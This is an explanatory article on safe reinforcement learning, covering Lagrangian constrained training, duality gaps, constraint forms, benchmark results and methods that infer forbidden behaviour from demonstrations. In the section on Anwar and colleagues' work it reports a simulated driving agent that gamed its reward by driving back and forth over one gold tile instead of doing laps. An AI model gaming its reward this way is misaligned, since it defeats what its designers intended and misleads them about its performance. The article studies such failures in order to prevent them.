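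Roy and colleagues let the designer name an event and set how often it may happen. The cost is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of time the event takes up, and the threshold is a percentage that anyone can understand. Ubisoft, the game company where they worked on the project, gives the example of allowing a character to jump 10% of the time. With five such constraints, the agent at first obeyed them all but never learned the task. It did both after the researchers added a sixth constraint, requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and used that constraint's weight to strengthen the task reward.

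OpenAI makes a broader argument for written principles in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It says that publishing a document on how its models should behave lets readers tell whether a surprising behavior is a mistake or a choice, and requires the company to make any change to the rules explicit. In August 2026 it amended the document to clarify how models should handle false premises, among other changes. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the document. A cost model is much harder to criticize. If raters disagree about which medical advice is dangerous, training produces some compromise between them that users can't read or propose changes to.

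OpenAI argues that what counts as "helpful and safe" involves value judgments that people disagree on, so even a very capable model could not just work out the answer. But it accepts that explicit rules will not capture everything that matters. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, dated January 2026, gives more weight to judgment than to strict rules and says it is probably underspecified in places. In it, Anthropic asks the model to respect standards that users might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as not switching to another programming language.

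The standard objection to writing safety requirements down is that people forget to state what seems obvious. Shah and colleagues explain that our surroundings already satisfy most of our preferences, so we rarely have to think about those preferences. For example, hospital staff keep fire doors clear, so an engineer who has never seen a blocked one may not think to forbid blocking them. Reviewers can dispute a bad rule on the list, but they may notice a missing one only after an accident.

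This is a good reason to collect human data, but it doesn't always justify training on them. Once a nurse has objected to the robot at the fire door, an engineer can write the missing rule in one line, which is easier for others to check than a neural network. The case for learning from people is strongest for tacit requirements, which are harder to write as rules. Roy and colleagues' method, for example, needs a program that detects the unwanted event, and nobody knows how to write one for "too fast near an unsteady patient".

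## How a constraint differs from a penalty

A penalty lowers the agent's reward when it behaves unsafely, while a constraint limits how much unsafe behavior is allowed. People easily confuse the two because the usual way to enforce a constraint is to apply a penalty and keep adjusting its size.

### Lagrangian training

The method is named after the Lagrangian, a formula that combines the reward and the cost:

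L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier and d is the threshold. Training repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy for a while on the reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost C.
3. Raise λ if C is above d, and lower it if C is below d.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new λ.

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a software library, gives the formula for step 3:

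new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

The developer chooses the step size η, and the maximum keeps λ from becoming negative. When step 1 uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, researchers call the method PPO-Lagrangian.

Suppose the designer of OpenAI's self-driving car accepts 2 collisions per million miles. Training starts in a simulator with no fine, and the car has 12 collisions. That is 10 over the limit, so with a step size of $1,000, the fine rises to $10,000. After more training the car has 5 collisions, so the fine rises by another $3,000 to $13,000. If the car then has only 1, the fine falls by $1,000 to $12,000.

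The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this approach is often the most practical way to train constrained policies. It explains that implementations usually train two extra networks, one to predict future reward and one to predict future cost. The policy then shifts toward actions that bring more reward than expected and away from those that bring more cost than expected.

The penalty increases only after the car has had too many collisions, so the method does not prevent violations during training. Ray and colleagues point out a related limit of standard algorithms that neither store past experience nor model the environment, which is that they must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

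### An example with two actions

An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has neither, and the expected cost can be at most 0.3. An agent that picks A with probability p has an expected reward of p and an expected cost of p, so the best policy picks A 30% of the time.

With a fixed penalty λ in place of the limit, the expected score is p − λp, or p × (1 − λ). If λ is below 1, the best policy is to always choose A, which has more than three times the allowed cost. If λ is above 1, the best policy is to always choose B, which earns no reward. If λ is exactly 1, every policy scores zero, so choosing A 30% of the time is no better than choosing it 0% or 100% of the time.

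As in the hospital example, the best constrained policy is only one of several that are optimal for r − λc, so training on that reward does not single it out. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that this happens whenever only a randomized policy solves the constrained problem, because every fixed reward also has a deterministic optimal policy. (IRL can run into the same tie, which is one way that a reward inferred from safe demonstrations can lead to an unsafe policy.)

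*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more natural example. A robot must spend at least a third of its time watching each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible in the space between them. Flipping a coin at every choice solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards reliably produces a policy that solves it.

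The all-or-nothing behavior arises because the trade-off is a straight line, with each unit of cost adding exactly one unit of reward. Many real trade-offs are curved. If a car can choose any speed, and the best reward available at cost c is √c, then a penalty of 0.8 leads to a cost of 0.39, a penalty of 1 to 0.25, and a penalty of about 0.913 to exactly 0.3. The right fixed penalty then works as well as a limit, but the designer would have to know the curve to find it.

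### Zero duality gap

For any λ, the highest value of L over all policies is an upper bound on the reward of the best permitted policy, because a permitted policy has C ≤ d and so the λ term either raises its L or leaves it unchanged. In the two-action example, this bound is 0.65 when λ = 0.5, 0.3 when λ = 1, and 0.6 when λ = 2. The lowest bound over all λ is 0.3, which equals the reward of the best permitted policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and that reward, and here it is zero.

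*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that a constrained RL problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same optimal value if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every constraint with room to spare. The result is not obvious, because reward and cost are not linear in the policy and such problems often have a duality gap.

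The proof uses occupancy measures. Take the best policy for a threshold of 0 and the best policy for a threshold of 1. Mixing their occupancy measures in proportions of 70% and 30% gives the occupancy measure of another policy, whose reward and cost are mixed in the same proportions. This policy's cost is at most 0.3, so the best policy for a threshold of 0.3 has at least as much reward. The same holds for other thresholds and proportions, so the curve of best reward against threshold never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and a standard theorem then rules out a gap. For policies represented by neural networks, the gap can be made arbitrarily small with a sufficiently expressive network.

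The result can fail when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the duality gap is positive and disappears only when the uncertainty is removed.

When the duality gap is zero, cost limits and fixed penalties give the same best combinations of reward and cost. The advantage of a constraint is that the designer can set the acceptable cost directly, not that it makes the agent both safer and more capable than any penalty could.

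### Why the multiplier oscillates

A zero gap guarantees the right value, but training can still end with the wrong policy. In the two-action example, if the four steps find the best policy each time, the agent always picks A while λ is below 1, and λ rises by 0.7 × η per round. Once λ passes 1, the agent always picks B, and λ falls by 0.3 × η per round. The rises and falls balance when the agent spends 30% of the rounds on A. Its long-run average is then exactly right, but in every round it follows either "always A" or "always B". A developer who stops training during an "always A" round will deploy an agent with more than three times the allowed cost.

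Paternain and three colleagues concluded in 2019 that training of this kind converges to the optimal solution. In 2021, they showed that the policy itself may not converge. They proposed including the current λ in the agent's state and continuing to update λ after deployment, so that the agent keeps switching between policies in the right proportions.

Another remedy is to make λ change faster than the policy. In the blog post's simulation of a similar two-action problem, the policy then settled on the right mixture. When λ changed more slowly, as it does in nearly all papers that use two speeds, according to the post, the policy kept swinging between the extremes. Ding, Wei and colleagues, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, developed methods whose final policy converges, not just the average.

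Control engineers have met this problem before. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* describes the usual update as integral control, because λ reflects the sum of all past violations. As a result, λ reacts late and overshoots. The paper's proposed update also responds to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that this version still oscillates. Their own controller reduced safety violations by up to 74%.

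### A limit on average cost is not a ban

Even the ideal policy in the two-action example takes the unsafe action, A, 30% of the time. If A means driving through a red light, few people would call the agent safe. An average also doesn't show how the cost is spread across runs. It is the same whether 30% of runs have a cost of 1 or 0.3% of runs have a cost of 100. In a language model, many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

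Ray and colleagues mention several stricter constraints that fit the same framework, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms. The table shows the main forms applied to an agent that makes the choice ten times per run and independently picks A with 30% probability each time.

| Constraint | Condition | Does the agent meet it? |
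|---|---|---|
| Average cost | The expected total cost is at most 3 | Yes, it is exactly 3 |
| Per-state limit | The expected cost is at most 0.3 in every state | Yes, it is 0.3 at every step |
| Chance constraint | The total exceeds 3 in at most 5% of runs | No, it does so in 35% |
| Conditional value at risk | The average total in the worst 10% of runs is at most 3 | No, it is about 5.6 |
| Almost-sure limit | The total is at most 3 in every run | No, it can be as high as 10 |

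A per-state limit stops an agent from offsetting unsafe actions in some states with safe ones in others. Under the average limit, a robot that passes through ten rooms could act unsafely every time in three of them, as long as it was careful in the other seven. A per-state limit on the expected cost still allows action A 30% of the time. To ban A, the limit has to apply to the actual cost of every action the agent takes, not the expected cost. Wachi and colleagues note that researchers use this form for extremely safety-critical applications such as planetary exploration and medical treatment.

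Conditional value at risk comes from finance, where it measures a portfolio's expected return in the worst cases (*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). To apply it to costs, the designer chooses a fraction of runs, such as the worst 10%, and limits their average cost.

The almost-sure limit need not reduce the reward here. An agent can pick A exactly three times per run and then stop, which earns the same 3 points as before. To do this, it must track its remaining budget, so some algorithms add that budget to the state.

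A stricter chance constraint limits the probability that any unsafe step happens. The agent in the table picks A at least once in 97% of runs. A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can enforce this constraint, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never higher than that number. Keeping the expected number at or below 0.05 therefore keeps the probability at or below 5%.

However, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two limits are not equivalent. A robot that gets stuck in an unsafe area for all ten steps in 1% of its runs meets the 5% chance constraint, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, twice the limit. The researchers still trained their robots with the limit on expected unsafe steps because learning tended to stall with the chance constraint, possibly because its signal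 is too sparse.

Uneven costs also occur in practice. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports on simulated cars trained with PPO-Lagrangian to reach a target. The cars stayed within the cost limit in 79% of 1,200 test episodes, but in 13% of the episodes, most of those that broke the limit, the cost was more than four times the limit. *SHAPO* (2026) similarly found, in tests on two simulated walking robots, that standard methods lowered the average cost but left a heavy tail of very high-cost episodes. Its own method consistently reduced that tail.

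### The Safety Gym results of 2019

Safety Gym has 18 constrained environments, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards. The robots are Point, a simple robot that moves on a plane; Car, which has wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Nine more environments have no hazards, so researchers can check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. Each episode has a new random layout, so the robot cannot memorize a safe route.

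Ray and colleagues limited the average cost to 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, which allows the robot to do something unsafe on 2.5% of steps. They trained each algorithm three times per environment from different random seeds and compared the results with a PPO agent trained without regard to cost. A normalized return of 1 means that an algorithm earned as much reward as the PPO agent, and a normalized violation of 1 means that it exceeded the cost limit by as much as the PPO agent did.

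PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.24 and a violation of 0.026. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and others published in 2017, had a return of 0.784 and a violation of 0.593. If the unconstrained agent had an average cost of 125 in some environment, these violations would correspond to costs of about 28 for PPO-Lagrangian and 84 for CPO.

Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that meets the constraint above any agent that breaks it, so the Lagrangian method won despite its low return. This contradicted the 2017 results. CPO calculates a new penalty at every update instead of adjusting the old one, and Ray and colleagues attributed its failure to approximation errors in harder environments.

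Safety constraints greatly reduced task performance, especially for the four-legged robot. Without constraints it learned to walk and do its tasks, but with PPO-Lagrangian its normalized return was 0.0. Ray and colleagues cautioned that they had tuned the algorithms by hand and that better scores might be possible.

### Constrained RL in 2026

The largest recent comparison is *CRAX*, whose simulator is fast enough to train each agent for 500 million steps with ten seeds. *CRAX* keeps the threshold of 25 and tests seven safe RL methods in 24 environments (eight tasks at three levels of difficulty). PPO-Lagrangian was still the most reliable, meeting the limit in 96% of environments, but it had the highest reward of any safe method in only 2. Two newer algorithms had the highest reward more often but met the limit less often. P3O had the highest reward in 8 environments and met the limit in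 71%, while the figures for FOCOPS were 6 and 83%.

One of the seven methods subtracts the cost from the reward, which makes it a fixed penalty. It met the limit in 88% of the easiest environments, the same as PPO-Lagrangian, but in only 25% of the hardest ones, compared with 100% for PPO-Lagrangian. The fixed penalty weight failed to keep the cost down when the hazards became denser or the task harder, whereas PPO-Lagrangian's adjustable weight kept it down.

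These rankings depend on tuning and on the number of seeds. Changing one general PPO setting raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on a box-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, more than FOCOPS earned. The 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the mean with three seeds, the number used in 2019, and ±22% with five. Small differences between methods in the 2019 results therefore mean little, although the gap between PPO-Lagrangian and CPO was large and averaged over 18 environments.

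Other researchers have found Lagrangian methods much less safe. In *SteinGate* (2026), these methods stayed above the cost limit on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The choice of settings is one likely reason. According to OmniSafe, if the initial λ or its step size is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if either is too small, the agent may break the constraint.

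Newer algorithms have made progress on the cases that were hardest in 2019. The method in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) had low violation rates by the end of training on four tasks, including one where the four-legged robot must reach a goal. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the threshold at zero, and its agents' average cost was at most 0.03 in each of 11 environments. The developers of both methods ran the comparisons themselves, and results like those on the box-pushing task suggest that better tuning could narrow the gap between these methods and older ones.

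The *CRAX* agents normally receive exact readings of their own joints and of nearby objects. When they learned from images instead, they earned less reward and broke the limit more often, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned anything useful. All these benchmarks supply the true cost at every step, which an agent with a learned cost model would not have.

Constrained RL now works on some physical robots. Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a humanoid and a small drone in simulation, then ran them on the real machines without further training. Their method takes the update closest to the one that would most improve the reward, choosing only among updates that should keep the constraint satisfied. The humanoid learned to squat and crawl within height limits, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles. The experiments used fewer trial runs per update than the theory requires,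 so the mathematical guarantees do not fully cover them.

They also compared their method with fixed penalties. On the squatting task, ordinary PPO with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as their method and performed about as well. But the right penalty depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. When they raised the penalties to make ordinary PPO safer for the drone, training became unstable.

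*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same difficulty. It tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the one with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return. In a task where a simulated car has to reach a goal, even the smallest weight reduced the return too much.

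## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

When a demonstrator avoids behavior that would yield more reward, that behavior is probably forbidden. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) builds on this inference. Its methods usually assume the reward function is known and look for the constraint that explains why the demonstrator accepted less reward.

If a porter always earns as much reward as the rules allow, any robot route that earns more from the same starting point must break a rule at some step, because otherwise the porter would have earned at least as much. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* proves this as a lemma. The lemma does not identify which step breaks the rule. If the robot's route goes through a ward, a kitchen and a loading bay, any of the three could be forbidden. Another demonstration that goes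 through the kitchen would show that the kitchen is allowed, leaving the ward and the loading bay as possibilities.

Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay built a method on this reasoning in 2018. They sampled trajectories that earned more reward than the demonstrations, and concluded that the constraint must rule out those trajectories but not the demonstrations. Many constraints fit that description, and the method had no principled way to rank them.

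### The maximum-likelihood method

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ranked constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations. They started from the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward, and added a set C of forbidden states, actions or features. Trajectories that touch C get probability zero, and the others are scaled up so that their probabilities still add up to 1:

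P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ avoids C, and 0 otherwise

Here Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over the trajectories that avoid C. If N independent demonstrations all avoid C, their joint probability is:

P(D | C) = exp(R(τ₁)) × … × exp(R(τ_N)) / Z(C)^N

The rewards and the demonstrations are given, so only the normalizer Z(C) depends on the constraint C. The maximum-likelihood C makes Z as small as possible without ruling out a demonstration, which means forbidding what an unconstrained demonstrator would most often have done. Forbidding trajectories that had total probability p multiplies the likelihood of N demonstrations by 1 / (1 − p)^N.

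Suppose a porter can go through the ward for a reward of 3, along the corridor for 2 or through the garden for 1, and takes the corridor on all five recorded trips.

| Forbidden | Z | Chance of taking the corridor | Likelihood of five corridor trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.19 | 24.5% | 0.00088 |
| Ward | 10.11 | 73.1% | 0.209 |
| Ward and garden | 7.39 | 100% | 1 |

Forbidding the ward makes the five trips about 238 times as likely, which is strong evidence for a rule against entering it. Forbidding the garden as well raises the likelihood by another factor of about 4.8, although the porter had little reason to go there. Maximizing likelihood alone therefore always leads to banning everything that no demonstrator did.

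A real task has too many possible combinations of bans to test them all, so Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with no bans and adds one at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature. At every step it picks the ban that rules out the most remaining trajectory probability without forbidding anything in the demonstrations. To find that ban, the algorithm computes what share of trajectories would ever touch each state, action or feature, counting each trajectory once however often it does so.

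Such a greedy search can miss the best combination of bans, but the shortfall is limited. After two steps, it removes at least 75% as much probability as the best pair of bans would, and after three steps, at least 70% as much as the best three. The guarantee never falls below 63%, however many bans the algorithm adds.

### When to stop adding bans

An agent that may do only what demonstrators did can't use a new corridor or recover from a position that no demonstrator was in. Scobee and Sastry therefore stop adding bans when the next one would improve the fit too little, measured by the KL divergence between the demonstrated trajectories and those the model predicts. In the porter example, the ban on the ward reduces the divergence by 1.09, and the ban on the garden reduces it by another 0.31.

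Their threshold was 0.1, so the algorithm would accept both bans. It would leave the garden open only if the garden's reward were about 2.25 points lower than the corridor's, because the model would then predict so few garden trips that their absence would produce a divergence below the threshold. The rule also doesn't account for the amount of data. The divergence is the same whether the porter avoids the garden on five trips or twenty, although a porter who was free to use it would avoid it on all five 21% of the time and on all twenty only 0.2% of the time.

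Another remedy, which they mention but did not use, is to subtract a fixed penalty from the log-likelihood for each ban. With five trips, closing the ward raises the log-likelihood by 5.5, and closing the garden too raises it by a further 1.6. A penalty of 2 per ban would therefore close only the ward. With seven trips, the gain from closing the garden would rise to 2.2, so the rule would close it as well. This rule does respond to the amount of evidence, but somebody has to choose the penalty.

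In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered constraints of all three types but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, which agents would rarely have done because the goal lay to the right. The algorithm inferred more false bans when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations.

Scobee and Sastry also analyzed recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle of the floor. They learned the reward from walks across the same space without the obstacle, then looked for constraints that would explain the detours. The algorithm identified some but not all of the obstacle's squares, and added three false constraints elsewhere. With a lower threshold, it might have found the missing squares, but it would have risked adding more false constraints.

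These errors reflect a choice about what to assume where the demonstrations provide no evidence. Inferring as few bans as possible leaves the agent free to act in those situations, which helps it do its task but may expose people to hazards that the demonstrators had no reason to approach. Adding more bans protects against those hazards but makes the agent less useful.

### Learning the constraint with a neural network

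A list of forbidden states is impractical for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network φ(s, a), whose output between 0 and 1 estimates whether action a is permitted in state s. The score of a trajectory is the product of the outputs along it, and this product takes the place of the all-or-nothing rule in the likelihood. Training alternates between the agent and the network:

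1. Train the agent to earn reward while keeping the expected cost, based on 1 − φ, below a small threshold.
2. Run the agent and compare its trajectories with the demonstrations.
3. Raise φ where the demonstrators go more often than the agent, and lower it where the agent goes more often.
4. Return to step 1 with the new φ.

The updates stop once the network can't distinguish the agent's behavior from the demonstrators'. In the porter example, the untrained agent goes through the ward 67% of the time and the porter never does, so φ falls fastest there. Once the ward is closed, the agent goes through the garden on 27% of trips, and φ starts to fall there too. To resist this drift, Anwar and colleagues subtract a penalty from the objective whenever φ is below 1 for a trajectory.

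The threshold in step 1 cannot be exactly zero, because the network never outputs exactly 1. Even if it outputs 0.99 at every step, a 100-step trajectory has a score of only 0.37.

Retraining the agent after every small change to φ would take too long, so the method reuses old trajectories. It weights each step by the ratio of the new φ to the old one, and collects fresh trajectories when the old and new policies differ too much. In tests on one robot, both the weighting and the fresh trajectories proved important.

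The method updates the network in opposite directions on safe states that both the agent and the demonstrators visit, which slows training and can lead the network to label those states unsafe. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Peng and Billard addressed this in 2024 by first picking out states that are reliably infeasible, then training the network only on those and the demonstrations.

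Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah (18 state variables) and Ant (113), which earn reward for distance covered. Both move backward more easily, but the hidden constraint forbade going more than 3 units back. Over ten training runs for each robot, agents trained with the learned constraint matched the expert's performance. A simpler method, which trained a classifier to tell expert trajectories from ordinary ones, did much worse.

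A third experiment supports their claim that ICRL can prevent reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a track and received 3 points each time it drove onto a gold tile. When trained on reward alone, it drove back and forth over one gold tile and outscored the expert, who drove laps. With the constraint learned from the expert, the agent matched the expert's score.

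The result makes sense because a hack by definition earns more reward than the demonstrator gets by doing the task properly, and ICRL treats earning more than the demonstrator as forbidden. For the same reason, the method would also ban legitimate improvements. If the robot found a faster route that the porters would have used had they known about it, the algorithm would forbid the route because it couldn't otherwise explain the extra reward. The experiment also doesn't show that a constraint is necessary, since a baseline that added a learned penalty to the reward did equally well on the track and on both robots.

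Anwar and colleagues applied the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots. The baselines' constraints prevented every violation, but the robots received less reward than agents trained with no constraint. These constraints were too restrictive, which had not been apparent while the original robot was copying the expert.

### Soft constraints and random environments

A ban can't describe the behavior of a porter who passes close to patients, but only rarely. Ashish Gaurav and colleagues inferred soft constraints for such cases in 2023. Their method searches for a cost function that keeps the demonstrators' average cost within a threshold while making the learner's policies as costly as possible. It keeps all the policies it has tried, so the cost function has to rule out earlier mistakes as well as the latest one. The developer must supply the threshold, because doubling both the costs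 and the threshold would allow the same behavior.

Randomness causes a different problem, because the maximum-entropy formula is exact only when every action has a predictable result. In 2021, David McPherson and colleagues replaced it with a version in which each choice depends only on what the demonstrator knows at that moment. Their version forbids any action whose chance of leading to a forbidden state is above a limit, so a careful driver who skids on ice has not broken the constraint.

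### Measuring uncertainty about the constraint

All these methods return a single constraint, so they don't show that the porter's trips are much stronger evidence for a ban on the ward than for a ban on the garden. Bayesian methods instead assign a probability to each candidate constraint. Suppose the learner gives each route an independent 10% chance of being forbidden before seeing any trips. After five trips along the corridor, the chance is 97% for the ward and 34% for the garden. A developer could then close the ward and ask somebody whether the garden is forbidden.

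Dimitris Papadimitriou and colleagues computed such probabilities by sampling candidate sets of forbidden states, which is impractical when states are continuous. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a network to approximate them. For each state and action, the network outputs the two parameters of a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each value of φ between 0 and 1 is. The agent has to satisfy constraints sampled from these distributions, which makes it more cautious where the data leave the constraints uncertain.

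*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer choose how cautious to be. If the developer sets a confidence of 90%, for example, the method is designed to return a constraint that has a 90% chance of being at least as strict as the true one. It uses a low value that φ exceeds with the chosen confidence, instead of the average of the beta distribution.

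Suppose φ is the share of people who would judge a lane change safe. If φ has a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1, its mean is 0.9, but with 90% confidence it is only known to be at least 0.77. With parameters of 90 and 10, which represent ten times as much evidence, the mean is the same and the lower limit rises to 0.86. More demonstrations therefore allow the agent to take more actions at the same confidence level.

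This also lets developers tell whether they have enough data. If the agent can't reach the required reward at the chosen confidence, they can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence. Subramanian and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations at 80% confidence. The reward rose with each increase, and violations always ended below 20%. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% lowered both violations and reward.

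The chosen confidence does not guarantee how the agent will behave. At 70% confidence, the share of runs with violations fell below 30% on four simulated robots but not on a fifth task, a pendulum task with higher reward on the forbidden side. A network estimates the confidence, and the estimate assumes that the reward is correct and the demonstrations are optimal.

### Exploring efficiently

The learner also has to try alternatives to find those that would earn more reward than the demonstrator. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much exploration is enough. They aim to recover the whole set of cost functions that explain the expert's behavior with as few prohibitions as possible, because demonstrations don't single out one constraint.

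The first algorithm visits the states and actions where its cost estimate could be most wrong. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and to 1 / ε², where ε is the allowed error. Halving the allowed error therefore takes about four times as many samples. The second algorithm explores more efficiently by using only policies that might be optimal. These policies earn high reward at low estimated cost, so they will run into any hidden constraint that matters to the expert.

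The second algorithm needed fewer samples than the other five exploration strategies tested in four small grid worlds. In two of the four, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones, even though the agent's performance approached the expert's. The missing constraints did not affect the expert's best route, so no amount of exploration would have revealed them. The guarantee covers only the constraints needed to explain the expert's behavior, and the expert may obey others.

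### The 2022 benchmark

Until 2022, researchers mostly tested their methods on their own tasks. Liu and colleagues built a common benchmark of five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. The driving tasks use recorded traffic from German highways. One has a speed limit of 40 meters per second, and the other requires a distance of at least 20 meters from other cars. Nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow, so Liu and colleagues trained artificial experts on constraints they had chosen and kept only the runs without violations.

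The table shows the share of 100 test runs in which the agent broke the true constraint. The second column shows results for Anwar and colleagues' method, the third for the benchmark's own method with beta distributions, and the fourth for a method that adds a learned penalty to the reward.

| Task | Single constraint | Distribution of constraints | Learned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 40% | 0% | 0% |
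| Ant | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% | 100% |
| Walker | 19% | 7% | 0% |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% | 42% |
| Highway speed | 31% | 24% | 14% |
| Highway distance | 41% | 31% | 19% |

Modeling uncertainty lowered violations on every task except Ant, where they were already rare. The learned penalty often led to even fewer violations, but its agents sometimes did little of the task. On the highway distance task, its average reward was −17.0, compared with 4.6 for the distribution of constraints. None of the methods was reliable, even though each task had only one constraint, a limit on a single quantity.

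The researchers then made some of the demonstrations break the constraint. The learners' violations rose as the share of these demonstrations increased from 20% to 50% and 80%. Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust, but it also got much worse at 80%. When the driving experts obeyed both the speed and the distance limit, the learners' violation rates stayed about the same, but their rewards fell sharply. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) later reported an imitation method that handles several constraints of different types.

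### Learning from safe data alone

Most ICRL methods explore by trial and error, so they may break the unknown constraint while learning it. The main earlier method that avoids exploration, ICSDICE, requires a second set of recordings that may contain violations. CF-KKT, the method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, uses only safe demonstrations.

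The method first learns from the demonstrations to predict what each action will do. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly and predicts the outcome. If the predicted reward, including what the agent could still earn afterward, is higher than in the original, the constraint network learns to mark the altered version as forbidden. These violations are only simulated in the learned model, so they don't hurt anyone.

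The method also looks for places where a demonstrator could have gained by moving slightly in some direction but did not, probably because a constraint prevented it. This is the idea behind the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for the best solution of a constrained problem.

In four simulated mazes, the researchers scored each learned forbidden area by dividing its overlap with the true one by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. On five simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. On one Ant task, ICSDICE had violations on 87.5 steps per 1,000 and CF-KKT on 2.8. CF-KKT used 50,000 recorded steps from experts, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps from worse policies.

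### Is the reward known?

If the porter avoids the ward because it smells, the learner will infer a rule that doesn't exist. Suppose the smell has a reward of −2 for the porter, which lowers the ward route's total reward to 1. Five trips along the corridor then have a likelihood of 0.063 without any ban, about 72 times as high as the learner calculates. The learner can also miss a real rule if its reward function leaves out the time that the ward route saves, because the porter's detour will then not look like a sacrifice.

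Anwar and colleagues defend the assumption that the reward is known by arguing that the main task is often easy to write down and the prohibitions are the hard part. That is plausible when the task is to reach a place quickly, but less so when a nurse has to weigh speed against a patient's comfort. Scobee and Sastry take a more careful approach in their obstacle test, where they learn the reward from the same kind of people in a setting without the constraint. Such a setting isn't always available. For example, a hospital can't suspend its safety rules to see how porters would behave.

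Recent work often still assumes a known reward, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) does in its problem definition. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops this assumption, along with the assumption that all demonstrators want the same thing. Its method sorts the demonstrations into groups, learns separate reward weights for each group and infers the constraints that all groups share. If porters in a hurry and porters who like quiet routes both avoid the ward, a rule against entering it is a better explanation than personal preference, unless they all happen to dislike the ward.

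### Is the demonstrator near-optimal?

The maximum-entropy model allows for lapses, but the learner has to assume how common they are. Multiplying all rewards by five describes a much more consistent porter. A single trip along the corridor then makes a ban on the ward about 148 times as likely, compared with 3 times for the original porter. If the real porter is less consistent than the learner assumes, one careless choice can lead it to infer a false rule. Assuming too little consistency can also mislead the learner. Under the original model, the porter uses the garden on 27% of trips when the ward is closed, so the learner treats the absence of such trips as evidence that the garden is banned. The more consistent porter would go there less than 1% of the time even if it were allowed.

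The calculation also assumes that the trips are independent. If the porter chose the corridor once and has repeated that route ever since, the five trips reflect only one decision, and the evidence for a ban on the ward shrinks from a factor of 238 to a factor of 3. Single trips by five porters who chose their routes separately would give much stronger evidence than five trips by the same porter.

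A single violation can be just as misleading. If the porter cuts through the ward once in an emergency, Scobee and Sastry's method rules out a ban on the ward, no matter how many trips went around it. Soft constraints can allow for such exceptions, but they may also allow careless violations.

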